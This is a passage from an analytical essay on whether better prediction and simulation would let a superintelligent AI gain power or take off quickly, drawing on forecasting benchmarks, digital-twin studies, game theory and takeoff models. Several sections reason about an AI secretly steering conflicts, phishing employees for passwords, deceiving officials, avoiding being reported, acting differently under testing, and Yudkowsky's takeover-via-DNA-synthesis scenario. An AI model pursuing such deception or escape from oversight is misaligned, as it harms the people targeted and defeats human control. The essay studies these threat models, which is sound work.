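Control also carries risks in a conflict that it does not carry in pinball. An AI that has to keep observing and intervening needs lasting access to whatever it is trying to steer, and each intervention gives its opponents another chance to notice and stop it. A plan that runs by itself avoids this exposure but depends on a forecast made at the start. Chaos is therefore most limiting for secret plans that an AI cannot correct once they are under way.

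### An AI only has to beat people

The last reply to Heninger and Johnson is that the physical limits on prediction also apply to an AI's human opponents, so forecasts slightly better than theirs may be enough for the AI to win.

The D-Day landings in 1944 show how this can happen. Allied forecasters had observations from the Atlantic and predicted a short break in the bad weather on 6 June. German forecasters had few such observations, and several German commanders were away from their posts because they thought the weather made an invasion unlikely. The Allies achieved surprise with a forecast that was only a day or two better.

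The Allies also had thousands of ships and more than 150,000 troops ready to act that day, and without them the forecast would have been of little use. A low limit on prediction also keeps competitors close together. In pinball, an AI with sensors 1,000 times better than a person's could predict about four bounces further. That could decide a contest that depended on the fourth bounce, but a rival could catch up by buying the same sensors. AI can still gain a large lead where the world is predictable and people have not yet worked out how to predict it, as happened with protein structures.

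Heninger and Johnson are right that no amount of computing power will let an AI predict particular events in a chaotic system far beyond the system's prediction horizon. But an AI would still have many ways to succeed, as their critics rightly argue. Chaos makes some plans unworkable and others dependent on constant correction, but it doesn't set a general limit on an AI's power.

### Can an AI predict better without new data?

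The Allies' forecast was better largely because they had better data. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall argues that data limit prediction in general, and that an AI therefore cannot become much better at predicting just by rewriting itself.

Benthall starts from a formula of Bostrom's, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent AI puts in proportionally more effort and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth levels off at a steady pace and there is no explosion. Benthall then asks how recalcitrant prediction is, using Bayes' rule as a model of an ideal predictor:

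P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) P(*H*) / P(*D*).

Here *H* is a hypothesis about the world and *D* is the data. The *prior*, P(*H*), is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(*D*|*H*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(*D*) is the probability of the data whether or not it is true. The result, P(*H*|*D*), is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data.

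In this model, an AI can improve its predictions in four ways:

- It can calculate the formula more accurately, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can change its prior, but without evidence it has no way to tell whether the new prior is better.
- It can get better data, which requires interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that an AI will not improve much by rewriting its own software, and that it would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

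The first two limits are real, but they may be a long way off. A perfect Bayesian calculation over every plausible hypothesis is far beyond any existing computer, so real systems use approximations, and better approximations can improve predictions enormously. In weather forecasting, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier study estimated that predicting from past records alone, by finding a past day that closely resembled today, would require about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now forecast well after learning from about 40 years of data. They learn general patterns of change instead of looking for a matching day, and they can apply what they learn from storms in one region to storms in another. They also ignore the small motions that would have made a close match so hard to find. If an AI improved its own learning methods by even a roughly similar amount, it would predict far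 better from the data it already had.

Benthall's argument is also weak where the rules are known. AlphaZero had no records of human chess games, but it could use the rules to generate as many games as it needed. Similarly, the OpenAI models that reduced the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25 in autumn 2026, as Maier reported, did not have to measure anything in the world.

The argument is much stronger for chaotic systems, though, because knowing the rules is not enough to predict them. Even an AI that understood physics perfectly would not know the current wind over a part of the Pacific where nobody has measured it. It could estimate the wind from nearby measurements, but the remaining error would grow. Google says in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) that the model's biggest advance is in the data it learns from. Google added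 live satellite images and weather station readings to its usual data, which come from physics simulations. Rain forecasts improved by up to 60% on one measure. Google also made the model's output more detailed, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement, but better learning methods alone could not have given the model information about clouds that formed in the last hour.

Benthall's conclusion that concern about superintelligence is "misplaced" goes further than the model supports, because the model covers only an AI with fixed hardware and the data it already has. An AI connected to the internet could buy satellite images, read millions of public sensors or break into private ones. Benthall lists the difficulty of getting data as unknown and accepts that the argument is not decisive. How much an AI could improve its forecasts would depend partly on who controlled the sensors,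 which is why Benthall recommends that people worried about AI pay more attention to rules on access to data. A government could deny an AI live satellite or telephone data even if it could not limit the speed of the AI's computers.

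## Can people, markets and governments be simulated?

Satellite images and telephone records might show an AI where people are, but it would still have to work out what they will do next. Scientists have no equations for human behaviour like those for the atmosphere. Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts by changing their plans. But people are often bad at predicting each other, so an AI could make many mistakes and still predict people better than its rivals do.

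### Is there room above human forecasters?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them.

People's mental simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six steps, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. Klein describes a professor who used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less expert forecasters named only two factors and relied mostly on their political views. The professor's predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. Sotala suggests that adding that reluctance to the model might have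 made it much more accurate. A computer could keep track of thousands of such factors.

Sotala's other main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other forecasters were about events 100 days away.

This is good evidence that most forecasters could do much better, but weaker evidence that larger or faster simulations would help. Sotala notes that some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala finds this encouraging because it suggests that a small improvement in a simulation can greatly improve a forecast. But it could also mean that superforecasters succeed through good judgement about a few factors, in which case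 an AI that simulated 10,000 factors might gain little. The result also doesn't show that anyone could forecast three times as far ahead as superforecasters do. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

Better forecasts may still be valuable where certainty is impossible. Sotala cites a paper by Klein and Daniel Kahneman that gives poker and warfare as examples of very uncertain activities that still reward skill. A good poker player loses many hands but still makes money over a year. Sotala adds that predictability depends on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed the theory behind it.

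Weather forecasters also find out every day whether they were right, but Poland abandoned socialism only once, so nobody could test the corrected model on the same event. An AI predicting a rare political event would have the same problem, however many factors it could simulate.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, without the bots seeing the humans' answers. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the top ten bots against the professionals. A score of zero means the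 teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual humans still had a slight advantage in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the spring, the bots did better than the humans on numerical questions but worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. With only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, that difference could easily be luck.

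Bots have also done well in an open tournament, the Summer Metaculus Cup. On August 20, 2026, a bot was leading and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model in its sample had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

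The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions are "dataset questions" about things like share prices and economic statistics, where AI may have an advantage because it can look up a lot of data quickly. The other half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

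Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

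### Are the AIs predicting events or copying the market?

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system can do fairly well by repeating it. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what that strategy would score on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would score 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market, and 442 were clearly less accurate. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons. (This test was slightly harsh, because it used a price ten days newer than the one that forecasters were shown.)

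The benchmark's baseline models scored 68.1 when they were given the market price and 51.5 when they weren't, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Those models lacked the search tools that the top systems use, so Cassi's system might do better without the price than they did. The Metaculus results are better evidence of independent skill, because the bots didn't have access to the professionals' forecasts. But an AI that mainly improves on market prices has only a small advantage over rivals who can read the same prices for free.

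The best human forecasters can sometimes beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared their forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the leading candidate in Alaska won. Sixteen races are too few to establish much, especially since Senate results tend to be correlated. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which the AI only matched the market.

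AI is much cheaper and faster than human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that hiring superforecasters to work on a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI can answer thousands of questions in that time. Even if each answer is only as good as a superforecaster's, an AI could forecast the results of far more possible plans.

Alexander also points out an exception that matters for takeoff: both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. AI solved one within months. An AI might therefore be worst at predicting what its fastest-moving rivals will be able to do.

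### Can a language model imitate a particular person?

Forecasting an election does not require a model of each voter, but an AI that wanted to persuade or deceive a particular official would need to know how that person would respond.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate 1,052 Americans. Each person gave a two-hour interview, and a language model then used the transcript to answer new questions as that person would. Because people don't always answer consistently, the researchers asked participants the same survey questions again two weeks later. The model matched participants' answers about 69% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were.

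Simulations that used only basic facts such as age, sex and race achieved about 71% on the same measure, so the interviews added 14 percentage points. The interviews seemed less useful for predicting choices than for predicting opinions, since the simulations based on them were much less accurate at predicting how people would behave in economic games with real money.

A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans who had already answered about 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The detailed personal data helped the twins rank people relative to one another but did not substantially improve predictions of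 a person's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's.

The two studies used different measures, which explains some of the apparent disagreement. Suppose 90% of people say they would return a lost wallet. A simulator that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time but doesn't help identify the people who would keep it. A simulator can therefore be highly accurate on a survey without being able to tell people apart, which is necessary for finding the one guard who would take a bribe.

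Language models are better at predicting how groups respond on average. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, which measured 476 effects on more than 100,000 Americans. A typical experiment might test whether a message made people more willing to support a policy. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was about 0.90 for studies that had not been published when GPT-4 was trained, so the model could not have remembered the answers. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of effects, and it was much less accurate on large trials that measured what people did outside a survey.

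A group's average behavior is easier to predict than one person's behavior, much as the temperature of a room is easier to predict than the path of one molecule. Individual quirks partly cancel out in a group of a thousand people, but they may determine what one official does.

### Would more data about people help?

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether rich data could predict how individual lives would turn out. Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict them for the rest.

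The researchers scored the predictions using R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best predictions scored around 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and around 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert, such as the mother's education and the child's situation at age nine. The teams tended to make their worst errors on the same families, despite using different methods.

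This is a serious problem for the idea that anyone with enough personal data can predict a person's future. But the challenge did not establish an upper limit on how accurate such predictions can be. About 2,100 families is a very small sample when each has 13,000 variables, and the surveys didn't include everything that might matter, such as a family's private messages. A modern AI with records on a hundred million people might find patterns that these teams could not. It would still struggle to predict that a teenager's grades would fall because of a car accident at 14, since data from before the age of nine could not include the accident.

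An AI also rarely needs to predict events six years ahead. It is often easy to guess where someone will be at nine tomorrow morning from where they were at nine today.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People are harder to predict when they know the prediction. If a forecaster announces that a bank will collapse on Friday, its customers may withdraw their money on Thursday and make it collapse sooner. Drivers who hear a forecast of a traffic jam may avoid the road and prevent the jam.

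In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can sometimes be correct even though people react to it. Suppose 80% of drivers would use a bridge if nobody made a forecast, and every ten-point increase in the forecast share deters another 5% of all drivers. If the forecast is *f*, the share who use the bridge is 0.8 − 0.5*f*. Announcing 80% would reduce the actual share to 40%. But setting *f* = 0.8 − 0.5*f* gives *f* = 0.53, so a forecast of 53% would be correct.

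This works because the crowd's response changes smoothly with the forecast. It fails for a single person who is determined to prove the forecaster wrong. If told they will take the bridge, that person takes the tunnel, and vice versa. Neither announcement can be correct, even if the forecaster has a perfect simulation of the person's brain.

An AI could prevent people from reacting to its forecasts by keeping them secret, but if it acts on a forecast, people may notice and react to the action. For example, if an AI secretly predicts that a share price will rise and buys a million shares, its purchase will push up the price, and other traders may work out that somebody knows something.

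To choose between actions, an AI needs to know what would happen if it took each one. Forecasters call this kind of question conditional. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

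Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the economy is more likely to be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. It might conclude that helping the Republicans would protect the economy. But voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak, in which case changing the election result would not help.

An AI could try to separate causes from coincidences by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to work through but not for an AI. Faster forecasting could be an advantage here, but only if the forecasts include the factors that matter and are accurate for each combination.

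Such forecasts are difficult to check because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. According to Alexander, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv instead. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and see what happens. This will show whether an AI can predict the effects of an action in a simulated society, though real societies may change in ways Freeciv does not represent.

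### Opponents can randomise

A person who suspects that an AI can predict their choices can let a coin toss decide. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. Suppose an AI is trying to match and can simulate its opponent's brain perfectly. If the opponent lets a fair coin decide, the AI wins only half the rounds, because simulating the brain doesn't predict how the coin will land. If the opponent uses a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the AI can choose heads every time and win 60% of the rounds.

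The AI does much better against someone who only seems random. If the opponent follows a hidden pattern that produces 60% heads, a perfect simulator can win every round. People who try to choose randomly without a coin tend to fall into such patterns. In the 1950s, Bell Labs engineer David Hagelbarger built a simple machine that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in people's choices. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%.

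Security services already use randomisation. Los Angeles International Airport has used a computer program since 2007 to randomise police checkpoints and dog patrols. The program is designed to work even if an attacker has watched the airport long enough to know how often each place is guarded. The attacker still can't know which places will be guarded tomorrow, unless they steal the schedule or find a flaw in how the computer generates random numbers.

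But randomisation helps only when someone has several reasonable options. A government with one undersea cable, for example, can't randomise where the cable is. Companies and governments also have to coordinate thousands of people, which is difficult if plans change at random. And randomisation removes only the advantage that comes from predicting a choice, so it doesn't help against an AI with enough resources to guard both exits.

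### What if the opponent simulates the simulator?

Two players of matching pennies cannot both predict each other perfectly. If they could, the player trying to match the other's coin would always succeed, and so would the player trying to avoid a match, which is impossible.

An AI and a rival that tried to simulate each other exactly would also use up their computing power. If the AI spends half its hardware simulating the rival, and the simulated rival spends half of that share simulating the AI, and so on, each layer gets half as much as the one before. The tenth layer would have less than a thousandth of the original hardware.

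Stopping early is also risky, as an example from Sherlock Holmes shows. Holmes is on a train to Dover, from where he can escape to the Continent, and his enemy Moriarty is following him. The train's only stop on the way is Canterbury. A naive Holmes would go to Dover, so Moriarty should go there too. A Holmes who expected this would get off at Canterbury, a Moriarty who expected that would get off there too, and so on. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury after one round of this reasoning, but Moriarty credits him with another round and goes to Dover, Holmes escapes. Moriarty loses because he overestimated Holmes, even though he reasoned further.

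John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944, in the book that founded game theory. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escaped to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes got away at Canterbury. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *p*. Holmes does equally well at either station when

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 60%. By a similar calculation, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. Neither can then gain by knowing the other's probabilities, and Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Faster simulation would not improve Moriarty's chances unless Holmes departed from this strategy. (A faster train might.)

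Mutual simulation can also help players cooperate. Two programs might each be written to cooperate only if a simulation shows that the other will. If each simulates the other, the simulations never end. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in which each program has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If the chance is 5%, the chain stops after about 20 layers on average, and the programs can cooperate. An AI that can read another AI's code might therefore reach an agreement with it that people could not, because people can't inspect each other's intentions this way.

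An AI's developers can run it in thousands of invented situations and see what it does, but the AI has no copy of its developers to experiment on. The developers could therefore predict the AI better than it predicts them, provided that it behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested.

### Are slightly better odds enough?

An AI does not need to predict exactly what any one person will do. Heninger and Johnson argue that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But an AI that needs a password from any one employee can write to 10,000 of them. If better simulation raises the share who reply with their passwords from 2% to 3%, the AI gets 300 passwords instead of 200, though either is far more than it needs.

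Small advantages also add up when someone can use them repeatedly. Hagelbarger's machine won only 53.3% of its rounds. With that chance of winning each round, it would be ahead about 74% of the time after 101 rounds and about 98% of the time after 1,001. In a financial market, an AI that was right about 53% of even-money bets, and staked 6% of its money on each, would typically multiply its money about sixfold over 1,000 bets. This growth couldn't continue indefinitely, because the AI's bets would eventually become large enough to move prices against it.

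This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that unpredictable individuals make society safe from manipulation. But it assumes that the AI's errors are independent and that failures do the AI little harm. If a simulator misjudges how people feel about a message, it may make the same mistake about all 10,000 recipients. A single recipient can also raise the alarm. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the message, about ten reports are likely, and the chance that nobody reports it is less than one in 20,000.

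When an opponent can end the attempts by noticing one of them, making more attempts does not guarantee success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, alerts the opponent with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of succeeding before the opponent notices is

*s* / (*s* + *d*).

If *s* is 10% and *d* is 5%, the AI succeeds 67% of the time, however many attempts it is prepared to make. Raising *s* to 15% increases this to 75%. Reducing *d* to 1% instead would increase it to 91%, so an AI might gain more from predicting who would report it than from predicting who would believe it. Predicting who would report it could be harder, though, because digital twins give less varied answers than real people and so are likely to miss those who react unusually.

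## Would faster simulation make takeoff faster?

One well-known argument for a fast takeoff depends on speed alone. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing speeds doubled every two years and AIs running on those computers took over the research. In his answer, which Hutter quotes, the AIs' speed doubles two years after they match human researchers. They can then do two years' work in one, so their speed doubles again a year later, then after another six months, then three, and so on.

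These times (2, 1, ½, ¼, … years) add up to four years, so if the pattern continued forever, the AIs would become infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year. Hutter thinks infinite speed is probably physically impossible, but today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the speedup could be very large before it had to stop.

Doubling the AIs' speed halves the time they spend thinking, but factories still have to make the faster computers. The weak premise is therefore that doubling the speed always halves the time for all the work. The table shows what happens if each round includes six months of manufacturing and testing that the AIs cannot speed up.

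| Doubling | Time if the AIs can speed up everything | Time if six months never shrink |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 8.3 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Eventually | Almost none | 6 months |

The first ten doublings, which make the AIs about 1,000 times faster, take four years without the delay and eight years with it. The next ten take a day and a half without the delay and five years with it.

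Faster simulation could shorten the delay, for example by revealing faults in a chip before a factory makes it. If the delay fell from six months to three, speed would eventually double every three months. That would be very fast, but still steady exponential growth. For the original argument to hold, simulation would have to remove the delay altogether.

Yudkowsky later gave up the argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he expects faster chips to play little part in a takeoff, because an AI would gain more from better algorithms and could spread onto existing computers instead of waiting for a new chip factory.

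### How abrupt would takeoff be?

Yudkowsky still expected an abrupt takeoff, and explained why by comparing AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. An AI's abilities might grow in the same way if each improvement helped it make more than one further improvement of the same size.

Yudkowsky suggests that the time needed to build sensors and machinery might slow an AI's growth, as late neutrons slowed the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in that reactor led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled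 every tenth of a second.

He doubts the delay would be long. In his scenario, an AI first rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power. It then works out how to predict protein structures and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. The resulting proteins build molecular factories, which build faster processors. The AI might experience the wait for its proteins as thousands of years, but people would see it take over within days.

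AlphaFold has since made the protein-prediction step possible, but the remaining steps have not followed. This is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because none has tried them.

Bostrom also takes seriously a takeoff lasting hours or days. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) describes Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence, or even from reasoning alone. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, replies that such conclusions still need confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but detecting it took until 2012 and required an enormous particle accelerator.

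Paul Christiano expects rapid but continuous change. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extraordinarily good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it to speed up research and the economy. On this view, the world would already be changing very quickly when the most powerful systems arrived, but no single system would come as a surprise.

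Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret human evolution. Human ancestors' brains grew about fourfold, and their descendants went to the Moon while chimpanzees did not. Those who expect abrupt gains think this shows that a modest change in a mind can enormously change what it can do. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it could easily miss a large improvement. AI companies are less likely to miss one because they are trying to make every model as useful as possible. If he is right, simulators would also improve in stages, and people would use earlier versions before the best ones existed.

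Economic history gives some support to both sides. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks machine intelligence could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. But the two earlier accelerations spread through whole economies, and no single inventor captured them.

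A third group expects the fastest gains to come from software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI takes over all research on AI while the number of computer chips stays the same. Better software would make the AI researchers more capable and cheaper to run, which would help them improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work.

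The result depends on which effect is stronger. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort makes AI software more than twice as efficient, and slows down if it makes the software less than twice as efficient. Eth and Davidson conclude from past data that acceleration is more likely. For example, between 2012 and 2017 the computing power needed to run an image-recognition program at a given accuracy fell to one-eighteenth. They think AI could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, much slower than the hours or days Bostrom describes.

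Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more cautious about the world outside the computer. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve: cells and machines can only work so fast, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and their laws restrict what can be done, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, and guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

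Simulation helps with only some items on Amodei's list. It can replace some of the waiting and make up for some missing data, but it cannot repeal a law or make a chaotic system predictable. Forethought also expects about a century of technological progress in a decade. It thinks progress would speed up most in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics and computational biology, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

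### The experimental bottleneck

Research faces an experimental bottleneck when it has to wait for tests that take a fixed time, however clever the researcher is. Drug development is an example. Luuk cites an estimate that about 10³³ molecules might make useful drugs. A chemist needs days or weeks to make one, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

Yudkowsky argues that progress in most fields is currently limited by how fast people think, not by their instruments. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. If the instruments were the limit, someone would keep them running, as astronomers do with large telescopes. The argument is somewhat weaker for biology, because cells keep growing overnight. If researchers became 1,000 times faster, however, their instruments would soon become the limit in almost every field.

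Luuk built a simple model of this bottleneck. An agent picks an idea from a collection, tests it, and keeps it if it brings an improvement. Some ideas can never work, and some become available only after others have succeeded, just as nobody could design a transistor radio before the transistor was invented. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which ideas to test, but doesn't test them any faster.

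Let *h* be the more intelligent agent's chance of picking the best available idea directly. The rest of the time it picks at random, and a share *r* of the ideas work, so its overall chance of picking one that works is *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*. If the less intelligent agent picks the best idea directly with probability *l*, the first agent finds its next working idea sooner by a factor of

*M* = [*h* + (1 − *h*)*r*] / [*l* + (1 − *l*)*r*].

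With *h* = 0.9, *l* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.1, this is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If half of all ideas work, *M* is only 1.7, because an agent picking at random also does well. If one idea in 100 works, *M* is 8.3. *M* cannot exceed *h*/*l*, which is 9 here.

Luuk sees a dilemma in this for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. Intelligence speeds up progress a lot only when good ideas are hard to find, and in the physical sciences, those are also the cases where each idea needs a slow test. A superintelligence could therefore be nine times faster than people and still take years.

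The ceiling of 9, however, depends on the assumption that the less intelligent agent picks the best idea 10% of the time, and nobody has measured that figure for human scientists. If they picked the best idea only once in 1,000 attempts, the ceiling would be 900. Luuk also simulated an agent that picks almost entirely at random, and in one scenario the superintelligent agent was 82 times faster.

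### Six simulated scenarios

Luuk ran the model 100 times in each of six scenarios and measured how long agents took to find every improvement they could. In the table, the ordinary agent picks the best idea directly 10% of the time, the superintelligent agent 90%, and the perfect agent always. The last column compares the superintelligent agent with the ordinary one.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect agent | Speed-up |
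|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, with many useless ideas added | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical research with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

A test takes one unit of time in the first four scenarios and 100 units in the two physical ones. In the digital and physical scenarios, the agents start with 10% of the relevant knowledge, and there are nine useless ideas for every one that might work.

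The superintelligent agent is nearly nine times faster than the ordinary one in both digital and physical research. But it needs 979 units of time for physical research, far more than the ordinary agent needs for digital research. The time each test takes matters more here than the agent's intelligence.

Approvals make ten key ideas slower to test, as if each had to wait for a committee. This makes the superintelligent agent's digital research almost five times slower, but the ordinary agent's only 1.6 times slower, because the ordinary agent was already spending most of its time on useless ideas. In a real example from Forethought, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. A faster simulation of the vaccine would not have brought the meeting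 forward.

### Could simulation remove the bottleneck?

The perfect agent takes 902 units of time in physical research, roughly 95 times the 9.4 it takes in digital research. Nearly all of this gap comes from the time each test takes, because the agent runs about nine tests in both scenarios. Physical research is also harder because the value of each idea depends on six others instead of four, which makes it harder to improve one thing without spoiling another, but this adds little to the gap.

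The model keeps that time fixed, which Luuk calls its "strongest structural commitment", but good simulation would change it. Suppose the agent could replace some of its nine physical tests with simulated ones that take one unit each. Replacing five would cut the total from 900 units to 405. Replacing eight would cut it to 108, which is still more than 11 times the digital figure. To match that figure, the agent would have to trust its simulator enough to replace the last physical test too.

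The perfect agent in effect has a flawless simulator, because it always knows which idea will bring the biggest improvement, but it still uses 100 units to test each one. Luuk accepts that no real agent could predict so well. But the model assumes that physical tests are necessary even for an agent that can, so it cannot show that they would remain necessary if predictions became reliable.

Simulation could also help an agent choose what to test. In this model, the ordinary agent needs about 88 tests in physical research. If a simulator helped it choose as well as the perfect agent does, it would need only nine, and its research would go almost ten times faster even though each test took just as long. If simulated tests then replaced the first eight of those nine, leaving one real test at the end, its research would go about 81 times faster than it did originally.

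Luuk objects that checking a new method of testing against reality also takes time. The objection is strongest for a single project. If checking a simulator took as long as three physical tests, a nine-test project would take 309 units of time instead of 900, so it would be about three times faster instead of 100. The same check would matter much less for a programme of 1,000 tests, which would still go 77 times faster. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could speed up later tests in this way, and that the model leaves this out.

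The main difficulty is building a simulator that can be trusted to replace real measurements. AlphaFold could replace some laboratory measurements only after it was trained on decades of them, and robots that do well in simulation often fail in the real world. If an AI needed new measurements for every field it entered, it would have to wait for them before it could rely on simulation.

### Centuries of simulation before each prototype

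Some people who expect a fast takeoff argue that fewer trials are necessary than today's research suggests. Engineers build many prototypes because, for people, building one is often quicker and cheaper than working out exactly how a design will behave. A mind that thought thousands of times faster could spend the equivalent of centuries simulating each design. It could also add generous backups in case some of its predictions were wrong. It might then succeed with the first prototype far more often than people do.

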